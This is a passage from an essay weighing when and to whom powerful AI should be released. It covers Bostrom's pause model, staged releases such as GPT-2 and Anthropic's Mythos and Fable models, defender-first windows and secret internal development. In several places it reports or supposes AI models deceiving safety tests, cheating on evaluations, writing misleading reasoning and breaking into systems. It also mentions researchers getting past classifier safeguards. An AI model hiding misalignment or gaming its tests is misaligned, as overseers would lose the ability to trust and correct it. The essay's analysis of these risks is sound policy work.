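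In one of his scenarios, research reduces the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months of the second phase and 25 percent a year for the next twelve months. The rate then drops to 5 percent for five years and 2 percent after that. If the capability already exists and the risk starts at 5 percent, the best pause is 3.6 months. If the risk starts at 20 or 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years, ending when the rate drops to 5 percent. By then a risk of 20 percent has fallen to about 10 percent, and one of 50 percent to about 26 percent. Even in the 50 percent case, where a launch would still have about a one in four chance of killing everyone, launching is the best choice in the model because more waiting would reduce the risk so slowly.

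The model also favours reaching the second phase quickly. Suppose that the first phase would normally take five years, with research removing 5 percent of a 20 percent risk each year, and that a developer could skip it. Bostrom's rates then give these results:

| Plan | Risk of universal death at launch | Chance that a person alive now lives to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the five years, then pause for 1.3 years | 10% | 87% |
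| Skip the five years and launch without a pause | 20% | 80% |
| Take the five years, then pause for nine months | 9% | 78% |

On the person-affecting view, hurrying is better even if the pause never happens, because about an eighth of the people alive now would die during the five years. For anyone who cares mainly about humanity's survival, hurrying gains nothing if the pause goes ahead and doubles the risk if it does not. Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but only "slow to berth" would appeal to both groups. "Swift to harbor" also depends on a burst of safety progress that nobody has yet observed, because nobody has had such a system to study.

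### Launching when the tests say so

In another version, the developer does not know how dangerous its system is. The starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Each time research cuts the risk by another fifth, the developer runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

In a simpler case, a system is equally likely to have a 5 percent risk or a 50 percent risk. A failed test raises the chance that it is the dangerous kind from 50 percent to 91 percent. A pass lowers that chance only to 34 percent, because even the dangerous kind passes half the time. A developer should therefore want several passes before launching.

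When the developer can test the system, the best plan is to use the results to decide when to launch, instead of setting a date in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and reduces the average launch risk from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Bostrom counts both as improvements, since the developer launches early mainly when the system has been passing its tests.

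This model assumes that the tests are crude but that the system being tested doesn't try to deceive them. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, warns that a misaligned superintelligence is likely to understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment. Such a system would pass more often than its real risk implies, and the developer would launch too soon. Bostrom also notes that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans in response to the results.

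### Who gains from haste

The best launch date depends on how long a person has left to live. Under the simplified rule, with a starting risk of 20 percent and k at 0.25, somebody with 10 years left has a yearly mortality of 0.1. She would accept a launch risk of up to 29 percent, so she should want the launch today. Somebody with 60 years left should want to wait 4.7 years, until the risk falls to about 6 percent.

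People whose lives are bad also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable, and that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should favour launching sooner. He rejects one argument for waiting longer, that a person who has reached about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more years, partly because old people seldom seem to agree. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of their remaining year for excellent health.

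His argument about the poor assumes that they would get the new medicine. One reader objected in the online discussion that it might go only to billionaires. If a tenth of the population got the 1,400 years and everyone else kept their 40, launching would still raise average life expectancy at any risk below 77 percent. But for the other nine-tenths, launching at any risk would shorten life expectancy. Many of the people who would gain most from haste in the model could therefore face the risk without getting the medicine.

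### The people the model leaves out

Bostrom says plainly that the model gives no weight to future generations. He told readers that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but sees it as one part of a more complicated ethics, or one party in a "moral parliament", and thinks it useful to work out what each party would want. Häggström calls the paper's statement of its limits "a kind of deniability clause". He argues that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the one about future generations until later, when it may be too late to matter.

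The surgery comparison and the advice about harbours hold only if we consider just existing people, and they are easy to repeat without that condition. The paper's subtitle does state it, and isolating one moral view is normal in philosophy. One reader reran the basic model on the assumption that living people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy would still be about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 percent to 6 percent. But about a quarter of the people alive today would die during the wait, which is a large sacrifice.

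The waiting rule also works for someone who cares only about humanity's survival, with m as the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity first. If m is 0.1 percent and k is still 0.25, the launch should wait about 16 years, until its risk falls to 0.4 percent. If m is 1 percent, the wait is 6.6 years and the launch risk is about 4 percent. Binder (2021) studied this trade-off in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk. These waits are much shorter than the millions of years in *Astronomical Waste*, but that figure was the longest delay worth accepting for a given gain in safety, assuming no other danger in the meantime.

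Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a criticism that applies even if we don't count future people's interests. Living people want things besides long and pleasant lives of their own, such as for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He agreed that the wish for the world to continue needed a separate analysis. That concedes a good deal, because the wish is very common among living people, whose interests the model is supposed to count.

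### Consent

A heart patient chooses whether to have the operation, but most people would have no say in the launch of a superintelligence. Häggström complains that the paper contains "not a word about consent". He thinks developers should need the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, but not of everyone, since that would amount to a ban. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a thousand years of life.

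In reply to a similar complaint from Kulveit, Bostrom said that a patient who makes the final decision can still use an analysis of the odds, and that his model does not cover who should decide. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it does not justify a developer in acting on it, because even a correct estimate of other people's interests does not give the developer permission to risk their lives. Premise 5, that the holder has the right to decide, therefore needs a separate argument.

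A footnote in the paper makes the problem worse. It allows the risk of everyone dying to be read as the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. One reader pointed out that, by the simplest calculation, it would then be acceptable to kill 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that killing a random group may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers match, and that the outcomes in the reader's version would be very unequal. Those differences are real, but a developer that launches a system it expects to kill people is doing more than allowing technology to advance.

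### Guessed inputs

Bostrom says he chose 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, and advises readers not to focus on exact numbers. The more important guess is the rate of safety progress. With a starting risk of 20 percent, a rate of 5 percent a year means launching at once, while a rate of 22 percent means waiting more than three years. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth.

The main tables also assume that mortality stays the same until the launch, which may make haste look better than it is. If ordinary medicine, or AI too weak to be dangerous, halved the death rate, the three-year wait under the simplified rule would grow to 5.7 years. Bostrom agrees that progress against ageing would be a reason to wait longer, and he models a fall in mortality separately, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is.

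Another assumption of the model is that death is the worst possible outcome. Some readers feared that a superintelligence, or the people who controlled it, might keep others in permanent servitude. If failure were as bad as success would be good, rather than only as bad as everyone dying, the acceptable launch risk under the simplified rule would halve to about 4.5 percent and the wait would lengthen to 5.9 years. But Bostrom also notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would make a given chance of misalignment easier to accept.

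### Models with different advice

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause human extinction in any year. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer. Suppose that running the AI raises incomes by 10 percent a year with a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, and that a planner wants the highest average welfare, counting extinction as zero. Welfare starts at 6 units, and a 1 percent rise in income initially adds 0.01 of a unit. If every doubling of income is worth the same, the planner should run the AI for 40 years and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction. If each doubling is worth half as much as the last, the planner should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4 percent.

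Jones also finds that people should tolerate far more risk if the AI reduces mortality. People gain less from extra money as they get richer, but they may value another year of life as much as ever. Bostrom's advice therefore depends on superintelligence curing ageing. If superintelligence would mainly make people richer, the case for accepting a large risk is much weaker.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) recommend adopting a powerful technology gradually while society learns whether it does irreversible harm. Suppose a new treatment would save 1,000 lives a year if every hospital used it, but there is a 10 percent chance that it will eventually kill 20,000 of its first year's patients. After a year, doctors will know whether it is deadly, even if only a twentieth of hospitals have used it. Making the other hospitals wait loses 950 lives that the treatment would have saved, but prevents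 1,900 deaths on average. If doctors could treat nine-tenths of the victims once they discovered the harm, waiting would prevent only 190 deaths, and every hospital should start at once.

Bostrom treats the launch as a single event that nobody can first try out on a twentieth of the world. He admits that the real transition may be more gradual, with many small advances and deployments. To the extent that it is, developers can learn from each step, and choosing a single launch date matters less than deciding how far to go before the next check.

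Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, disagrees with Bostrom about when most of the danger arises. Gan models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and safety research. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, which can happen at any time during development. The danger comes both from each month that a powerful model is running and from each advance to a stronger one. A pause prevents only the danger from advances.

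A regulator in this model promises that the monthly risk will never exceed roughly 1 percent and that no advance will come more than a year late, in case a foreign rival takes the lead. At full speed, development takes 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75 percent of the time. To keep within the risk limit, safety research must make the final model about 57 times less dangerous. That research would take at least 17 months even if the company used all its computing power for it, and the deadline allows 30 months in total.

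The company is most likely to keep both promises if it does safety research first and then develops the models at the normal pace. Its computing power quadruples every year, so if it starts development a year late, it can follow the original schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half and use the rest for more safety research. If that research is just productive enough for the plan to work, the risk of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the company's services over five years, and all of it over the first two. If the research is as productive as in Gan's main scenario, the company can begin development after seven and a half months, and customers lose only about 4 percent over five years.

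These figures rest on the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, not on measurements. But the model is useful for explaining what a pause can achieve at different times. As Bostrom says, a late pause may improve safety more per month, because researchers have better systems to study and their findings have less time to become outdated. But an early pause protects everything that comes after it, and a late pause cannot undo a disaster that has already happened.

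Bostrom's late pause is better if all the danger comes at launch, but if much of it comes earlier, some of the waiting should happen earlier too. The break-in at Hugging Face, mainly by an unreleased OpenAI model, shows that at least some of the danger comes before launch. That is a reason to do more safety research before reaching the dangerous capability, rather than count on the pause afterwards.

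### Who could carry out the pause

A badly run pause could do more harm than no pause. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. Governments might impose a pause too early, find that it achieved nothing, and refuse to try again. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and methods might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. Or the pause might never end, because the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer a few more years of safety.

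One reader replied in the online discussion that most of these describe failed pauses, and that a successful one would also stop progress in chips and methods. That is true, but a government choosing a policy has to consider how likely it is to fail. Another reader suspected that the model would lead to waiting forever, since the result would be the same three-year wait each time it was consulted. But the recommended wait gets shorter as long as safety research is making progress. After the first year of a three-year wait, the risk is lower and the recommended wait is about two more years. The wait becomes endless only if people keep postponing the launch after the risk has fallen far enough.

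Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead. Such a pause needs no new government powers, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the leader is only a few months ahead. In his scenario, the first 3.6 months of a pause would cut a 20 percent risk to about 14 percent. Cutting it to 10 percent would take another year, which the leader probably has only if its competitors agree to wait too.

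## Partial release: some users first, or the developer alone

A developer whose competitors will not wait can still choose who gets its technology first. This has long been the practice in computer security, where people who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker before they tell the public.

### Telling the software maker first

If the finder of a flaw publishes it at once, attackers learn about it while every copy of the program is still vulnerable. If the finder never publishes it, the program's maker may leave it unrepaired for years, because a repair costs the maker money and an attack mostly hurts its customers. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled this as a choice of deadline. A coordinator decides how long to keep the flaw secret, and the maker decides when to ship a repair, or patch. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result by saying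 that the best deadline is long enough for the maker to write the patch but short enough to make it hurry. The usual deadline is now 90 days, with a possible extension of 30.

Suppose a maker can write a patch in 60 days if it hurries, but takes 200 days if nobody presses it. Until the patch is ready, the flaw costs customers $10,000 a day if it has been published and an average of $1,000 a day if it is kept secret, because some attackers find it on their own.

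| Deadline | Patch arrives | Customers' loss |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | Day 60 | $600,000 |
| 30 days | Day 60 | $330,000 |
| 60 days | Day 60 | $60,000 |
| 90 days | Day 90 | $90,000 |
| None | Day 200 | $200,000 |

A 60-day deadline is best here, but the coordinator seldom knows how long a patch will take. If this one needed 75 days, a 60-day deadline would cost customers $210,000 and a 90-day deadline $90,000, so it makes sense to allow some extra time.

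Secrecy protects customers only until attackers find the flaw themselves. Landolt and colleagues point out that AI models now find flaws cheaply, and that attackers can turn a published patch into a working attack within hours, rather than the days or weeks it used to take. If a secret flaw cost customers $5,000 a day instead of $1,000, the 90-day deadline would cost them $450,000, not much less than publishing at once. Makers would then need shorter deadlines and faster patches.

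### GPT-2

OpenAI tried staged release with a language model in 2019. On 14 February it announced GPT-2, which could continue a text for several paragraphs, but it published only the smallest of four versions. It feared that people would use the largest version to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. It released two larger versions in May and August and the largest on 5 November, which Commey counts as 264 days after the announcement.

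In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had also built a detector that recognised the largest model's writing about 95 percent of the time, but considered this too unreliable to use alone.

The delay lasted about six months, less than OpenAI had planned, because in August two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the largest version. No wave of fake news followed, which makes it less likely that the delay was what prevented misuse. OpenAI later admitted that it had been too cautious, but the delay probably did the public little harm, since the model had few practical uses. It also gave researchers time to study machine-written text before it became common.

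### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that gave much more reason for worry. It was a general-purpose model, but according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead it created Project Glasswing, a defender-first window, which is a period when only people who protect against misuse have access.

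The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

On the day of the launch, the software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, thought the caution was justified, though he observed that announcing a model is too dangerous to release is also good publicity. He checked one of Anthropic's examples, a flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running the OpenBSD operating system, and found a recent fix in 27-year-old code. He also quoted Anthropic's comparison of how well its models could turn known Firefox flaws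 into working attacks. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), published on 22 May. By then, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious.

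Open-source software, which is often maintained by volunteers, did much worse. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found, by the model's estimate, 6,202 serious flaws. Human reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that about 91 percent were real and 62 percent were serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14 percent. Anthropic's public dashboard, which also counted less serious flaws, listed 1,596 reports to 281 projects and 97 known patches, according to a message on the security mailing list Openwall (2026).

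In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without giving details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep the details of unpatched flaws secret. At the launch, it published cryptographic hashes of many of them, short codes that will later let anyone check what it knew in April. But outsiders cannot tell from a hash how serious a flaw is, so they still cannot judge the programme's total benefit.

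Timing partly explains the low number of patches, because 22 May was only 45 days after the launch and most makers were still within their 90 days. Anthropic also thought it had missed some patches that maintainers released without announcing them. But it admitted that the shortage of people to check and repair flaws was a problem. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

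Companies fixing their own code moved faster, even with a weaker model. In three weeks, users of a new security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already public. Finding flaws was no longer the slowest step, so paying people to repair open-source software might have done more good than giving another large company a better model for finding flaws.

### Who was left out

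Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) acknowledged that the first partners included few organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware. It announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, many from those industries, and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if that meant only 200,000, the programme had reached about one in a thousand.

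That fraction understates the protection, because a patch from Microsoft or Apple protects people who have never heard of Mythos. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But a hospital with its own software, or a water company with badly configured controls, cannot rely on somebody else's patch. These defenders had to wait for access or use a weaker model.

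Everyone who wanted the model for something other than security also had to wait. A biologist or an accountant, for example, went without its better reasoning because of its hacking skills. Willison, who was not a partner, said he could live with that if it gave trusted teams more time. That seems fair for a wait of a few months, especially as the public could still use Anthropic's other models.

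### A public version with safeguards

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use. Selected defenders received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. The public had waited 63 days since the announcement of Mythos Preview (see also Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). The defenders' lead was somewhat longer, because many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement.

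The safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests and answers. When they detect one, an older model answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, so that a person who got slightly past the safeguards would still be far from anything dangerous. It said the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average.

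This is a better way to divide a technology than by user alone. The biologist gets nearly everything she wants, and only people who need the hacking skills have to prove who they are. Dividing it this way also weakens the case for the earlier wait, if Anthropic could have built the safeguards sooner. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch. If it had done so in April, the public might have waited less. But on 2 June, a week before the launch, Anthropic wrote that to its knowledge no developer had sufficiently strong safeguards. Either Anthropic finished the work very quickly or it lowered its standard, and its public statements do not make clear which.

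The release lasted three days. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using either model, after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the researchers' demonstration had revealed only a few minor, known flaws. In later tests by Anthropic, several weaker models found the same flaws. If those tests were fair, the suspension took the whole model away from the public to keep almost nothing from attackers.

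Access returned on 1 July, 85 days after the original announcement. A new classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Selected American organisations had regained Mythos 5 a few days earlier, while foreign partners were still waiting for it.

Public access to the hacking skills is still restricted. By November the public could use Fable 5.2, but older models answered many of the questions users asked it about cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Security teams could apply for more access through a verification programme, which has had three levels since October. So Anthropic's staged release ended after about two months for most purposes and has become a permanent restriction for the rest. A permanent restriction needs a stronger justification, because its defenders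 can no longer argue that everyone will have access soon.

### Why attack figures cannot settle it

Counting attacks will not show whether the defender-first window worked. A rise in AI-assisted attacks could come from criminals using other companies' models, and many victims may have had weaknesses, such as badly configured controls, that no Glasswing patch would have fixed.

Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without the window. If Mythos Preview had gone to everyone in April, attackers might have done far more damage, or small defenders might have used it to protect themselves. A better test would compare programs the partners scanned with similar programs they didn't scan. Researchers could count how often attackers exploited each group, and how many of the flaws Mythos found were exploited before a patch arrived. Anthropic has most of the records needed and could publish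 them once the patches are widely installed.

### Why a head start helps

Landolt and colleagues modelled this kind of release as a race between a defender and an attacker over the same flaws, in which each takes one step a week. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. It takes about nine more weeks before everyone has installed it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an attack, or work backwards from the patch once it ships. An AI laboratory decides how long the defender has the new AI model before the attacker gets it.

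Each attempted step has a chance of succeeding, which depends on the AI model. If a step succeeds with probability κ (kappa) each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average. With Mythos Preview, the attacker's chances are 0.31 for finding a flaw and 0.26 for writing an attack:

average time to an attack = 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks

The defender's chances are higher, at 0.31 for finding the flaw, 0.31 for writing the patch and 0.37 for testing it. But there are more steps, and shipping takes another week, so the patch takes 10.2 weeks. The same calculation with the paper's figures for Opus 4.6 gives the other times:

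| Who has Mythos Preview (anyone else has Opus 4.6) | Attack ready | Patch shipped | Who is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| The defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

Giving both sides a better AI model speeds up the attacker more, because Mythos improved most at writing attacks. Giving the defender early access speeds up the defender more. The defender therefore benefits from being more capable than the attacker, and gains little when both sides improve. In the full model, moving both sides from GPT-4o, a much older AI model, to Mythos Preview hardly changes the defender's losses and makes attacks more frequent.

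Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best window for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks, which would have made attacks about a fifth less frequent than under immediate public release. This length is not a good guide to policy. It assumes the two sides are racing over two flaws, and with one flaw the best window is about 12 weeks. It also depends on the cost of delay to the laboratory, which the researchers had to assume. The success rates are informed guesses, which the researchers got by asking GPT-5.1 to play five security experts and estimate them from test results.

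The support for some head start is more convincing. When Landolt and colleagues varied the success rates across the range over which the panel disagreed, early access remained the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of trials, depending on which new model the laboratory was releasing. The speed of writing and testing patches had the largest effect on the defender's losses, which is consistent with what happened to open-source maintainers in May.

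However, the model assumes a single defender who always gets the new AI, so nobody is left out. It also assumes that the attacker cannot steal the AI or get an equally good one from another company. A longer window therefore never becomes useless, though its downsides grow. Both assumptions are much too optimistic for a real developer.

### Whether the defenders finish in time

Commey's model, which also gives the rates at which attackers find substitutes, allows for this problem. A defender-first window achieves its purpose only if the selected defenders put their protection in place before attackers get a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate of μ (mu) a year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ_S and the window lasts τ (tau) years, the chance of success is:

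μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S) × τ))

The fraction is the chance that defenders finish before attackers find a substitute, if nobody ever releases the model. The rest is the chance that one side or the other finishes before the window closes. Suppose defenders deploy at a rate of 2 a year, which means that they take six months on average. With Commey's attacker rate of 0.95 and a six-month window:

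2 / 2.95 × (1 − e^(−1.475)) = 0.678 × 0.771 ≈ 52 percent

There is a 25 percent chance that attackers get a substitute first, and a 23 percent chance that the window closes before either side is ready. Changing one number at a time shows what would help:

| Change | Chance that defenders finish in time |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| Window of 63 days, as with Mythos Preview and Fable 5 | 27% |
| Window of one year | 64% |
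| Window that never closes | 68% |
| Attackers find substitutes half as fast | 57% |
| Defenders deploy twice as fast | 74% |

Helping defenders work twice as fast is better than making the public wait forever. The public also loses nothing by it, so a developer should hire people to write patches before it lengthens the window. The 27 percent figure is a little unfair to Anthropic, because Fable 5 had safeguards and did not give attackers all of Mythos's capabilities.

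These chances apply to one typical deployment and do not measure how much software is protected overall. If the selected defenders look after half of the software that attackers might target, a 52 percent chance of success protects about a quarter of the total on average. Commey also warns that a long window can be almost useless. If defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months, a one-year window succeeds 11 percent of the time, and any extension would add less than one percentage point.

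In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the Mythos class within 6 to 12 months. If a software maker takes its full 90 days to patch a flaw and its customers take another nine weeks to install the patch, the whole process takes about five months. That fits inside six months only if Anthropic reports the flaw almost immediately. On 22 May it still had 827 confirmed flaws to report and thousands more to check.

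Commey recommends tying the window to milestones, such as tested patches and the number of open-source programs covered, instead of a date. A developer could also set a latest date so that slow defenders do not keep everyone else waiting indefinitely. Without records of what the selected users protected, outsiders cannot tell whether early access gave defenders a head start or just favoured large companies.

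### Models that only their developer uses

Developers may soon keep their strongest models to themselves. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the stronger models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use only, while others wanted to stop training new ones altogether.

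Employees had two main worries. One was that training by trial and error rewards a model for passing tests, so a more capable model also gets better at cheating on them. The other was that researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the strongest models increasingly omit their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. The employees are unnamed, but their accounts deserve some weight because they can see models that outsiders cannot.

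Keeping a model internal prevents the public from misusing it, as long as nobody steals it. It protects much less against a model that the developer cannot control, because the developer still runs the model, often giving it access to company computers and using it in research. Unreleased models have already caused security incidents, some outside the companies that built them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said Anthropic's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models, and that the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

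Restricting the model to internal use therefore satisfies premise 2, that holding back helps to solve the priority problem, only for some problems. It helps a great deal if the problem is amateurs with a hacking tool. If the problem is loss of control, the developer also has to limit its own use of the model or stop running it.

The public can still get some of the benefits of a model that its developer keeps internal. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone can read a published proof without access to the model. A developer could do the same for medicine by running the model on outside researchers' problems and returning the answers. But the developer would then choose which problems mattered, and researchers could not explore freely. Network defenders would lose more than mathematicians, because protecting a network takes continual work that no single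 publication can replace.

The developer also benefits from the arrangement if the model speeds up its own research. Commey notes that a laboratory may prefer more restriction than is good for society, because control protects its revenue and its customers' dependence on it. A company may keep its best model for itself out of caution, but it may also do so to stay ahead.

### The case against secret development

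A company that keeps a model to itself may also keep the model's abilities secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, argues against such secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means a system at least as good as the best people at every intellectual task. He estimated that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after first having it. He expected leaders to keep AGI secret for longer because they would fear public anger, competitors and a government shutdown.

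His main concern is that secrecy would reduce scrutiny. In a secret project, a few dozen people would judge whether the system was safe, and a similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Developers can correct many faults after they appear, but a capable system with the wrong goals might try to hide them, and even one undetected fault of that kind could be catastrophic.

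Suppose 30 insiders each have a 2 percent chance of noticing such a fault. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 percent. With 10,000 outside researchers, each with a 0.05 percent chance, it is above 99 percent. Real researchers share methods and blind spots, so the improvement would be smaller. If there is a 30 percent chance that no existing method can reveal the fault, even a million researchers would have at most a 70 percent chance of finding it. Outsiders are also useful because they have less reason to want the answer to be "safe".

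Kokotajlo also fears concentrated power. The few people in charge of a secret AGI could use it to take over the government, or to avoid being held responsible for reckless decisions. He used to think the best protection was for good people to build AGI first, but now thinks that even good people would be tempted. One reader replied that publicity would not spread the power, because the president would take control of the project. That is a serious objection, but legislators and courts can only resist a project they know about.

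### The case for secrecy

Kokotajlo once believed that announcing progress would make competitors race harder, and that the winner would be whoever took the least care. He changed his mind because he now expects them to race as hard as they can anyway. He also thinks secrecy works better against the public than against rival governments. Most of Congress didn't know about the US atomic bomb project, but the Soviet Union did.

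Another reader pointed out that this analogy is weaker for competing companies, because American AI companies probably don't spy on one another as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on the bomb project. Announcing a model's test scores could show competitors which research works and help them raise money. Giving outsiders access to the model could let competitors train their own models on its answers, and could help people misuse it.

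A lead over competitors improves safety only if the leader uses it for safety work. Suppose a company has a six-month lead and publishing its results shortens that to four. In Bostrom's pause scenario, most of the early progress comes in the first 3.6 months, which the company would still have. The last two months would cut the remaining risk by only about a twentieth, and outside scrutiny could plausibly cut it by more. If the company had only a two-month lead, losing it would do much more harm. The rates are guesses, but if they are roughly right, a company with a comfortable lead has the weakest excuse for secrecy.

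Kokotajlo would keep model weights away from terrorists, but have companies publish their internal models' test scores and their reasons for believing the models are safe. Companies would give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access, and employees could criticise the safety arguments in public without asking permission. This is another kind of staged release, in which the early users look for faults in the model itself rather than in other people's software. A company worried about helping competitors could begin by giving a few hundred researchers access and publishing the safety argument, which reveals less than the model does.

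Anthropic has promised something narrower. In June it said it would give selected US government bodies early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that these bodies could run independent tests before broad release. That would involve people outside the company, but few of the academics and critics Kokotajlo has in mind. Because the tests are tied to release, they have no deadline if a company never intends to release a model, even though its staff may be using it every day. Outside testing of such models should begin before the company puts them to work.

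## Who has the right to decide

Premise 5 is that the holder has the right to decide and is fit to judge. But the right to decide and the ability to judge well may belong to different people. An inventor may own a cure and know nothing about epidemics. Outside testers can tell a developer that its model is dangerous, but the developer normally still decides what to do about it.

### What an inventor owes

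In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) defends a medical researcher who makes a drug and refuses to sell it except on his own terms. Nozick thinks that people may take unowned things as property only if this leaves nobody worse off. So nobody may claim the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes, because other people could otherwise have drunk from it. The researcher passes this test because he used chemicals that are easy to get and left plenty for everyone else. Patients who can't meet his terms are no worse off than if he had never made the drug.

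The same reasoning would protect a researcher who sold to nobody, but it does not protect a patent owner who stops a rival. Nozick says people who independently invent the same thing should be free to use and sell it. Since few people try to reinvent something they have heard of, he suggests limiting a patent to roughly the time that independent discovery would have taken. In the earlier example of the device and the cure, Nozick's test lets the inventor keep her device secret, even though 2,000 people die before the rival's device arrives. But she has no right to then use a patent to block the rival for three years, because another 3,000 people would die who would have lived if she had never invented anything.

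Peter Singer's essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972) uses a different case, in which a man walks past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. He ought to wade in, even though he will muddy his clothes. He did not put the child there, and walking on would leave the child no worse off than if he had stayed at home, but nearly everyone would condemn him for it. Singer concludes that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. An inventor who could save thousands of people by posting a set of plans is in much the same position as the man at the pond.

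Nozick and Singer are partly answering different questions. Nozick asks what other people may force the researcher to do, and Singer asks what the researcher ought to do. Someone could consistently believe that the police may not seize the cure and that the researcher who withholds it is behaving monstrously. Ownership may therefore be a reason not to seize the cure, but it doesn't justify withholding it from patients.

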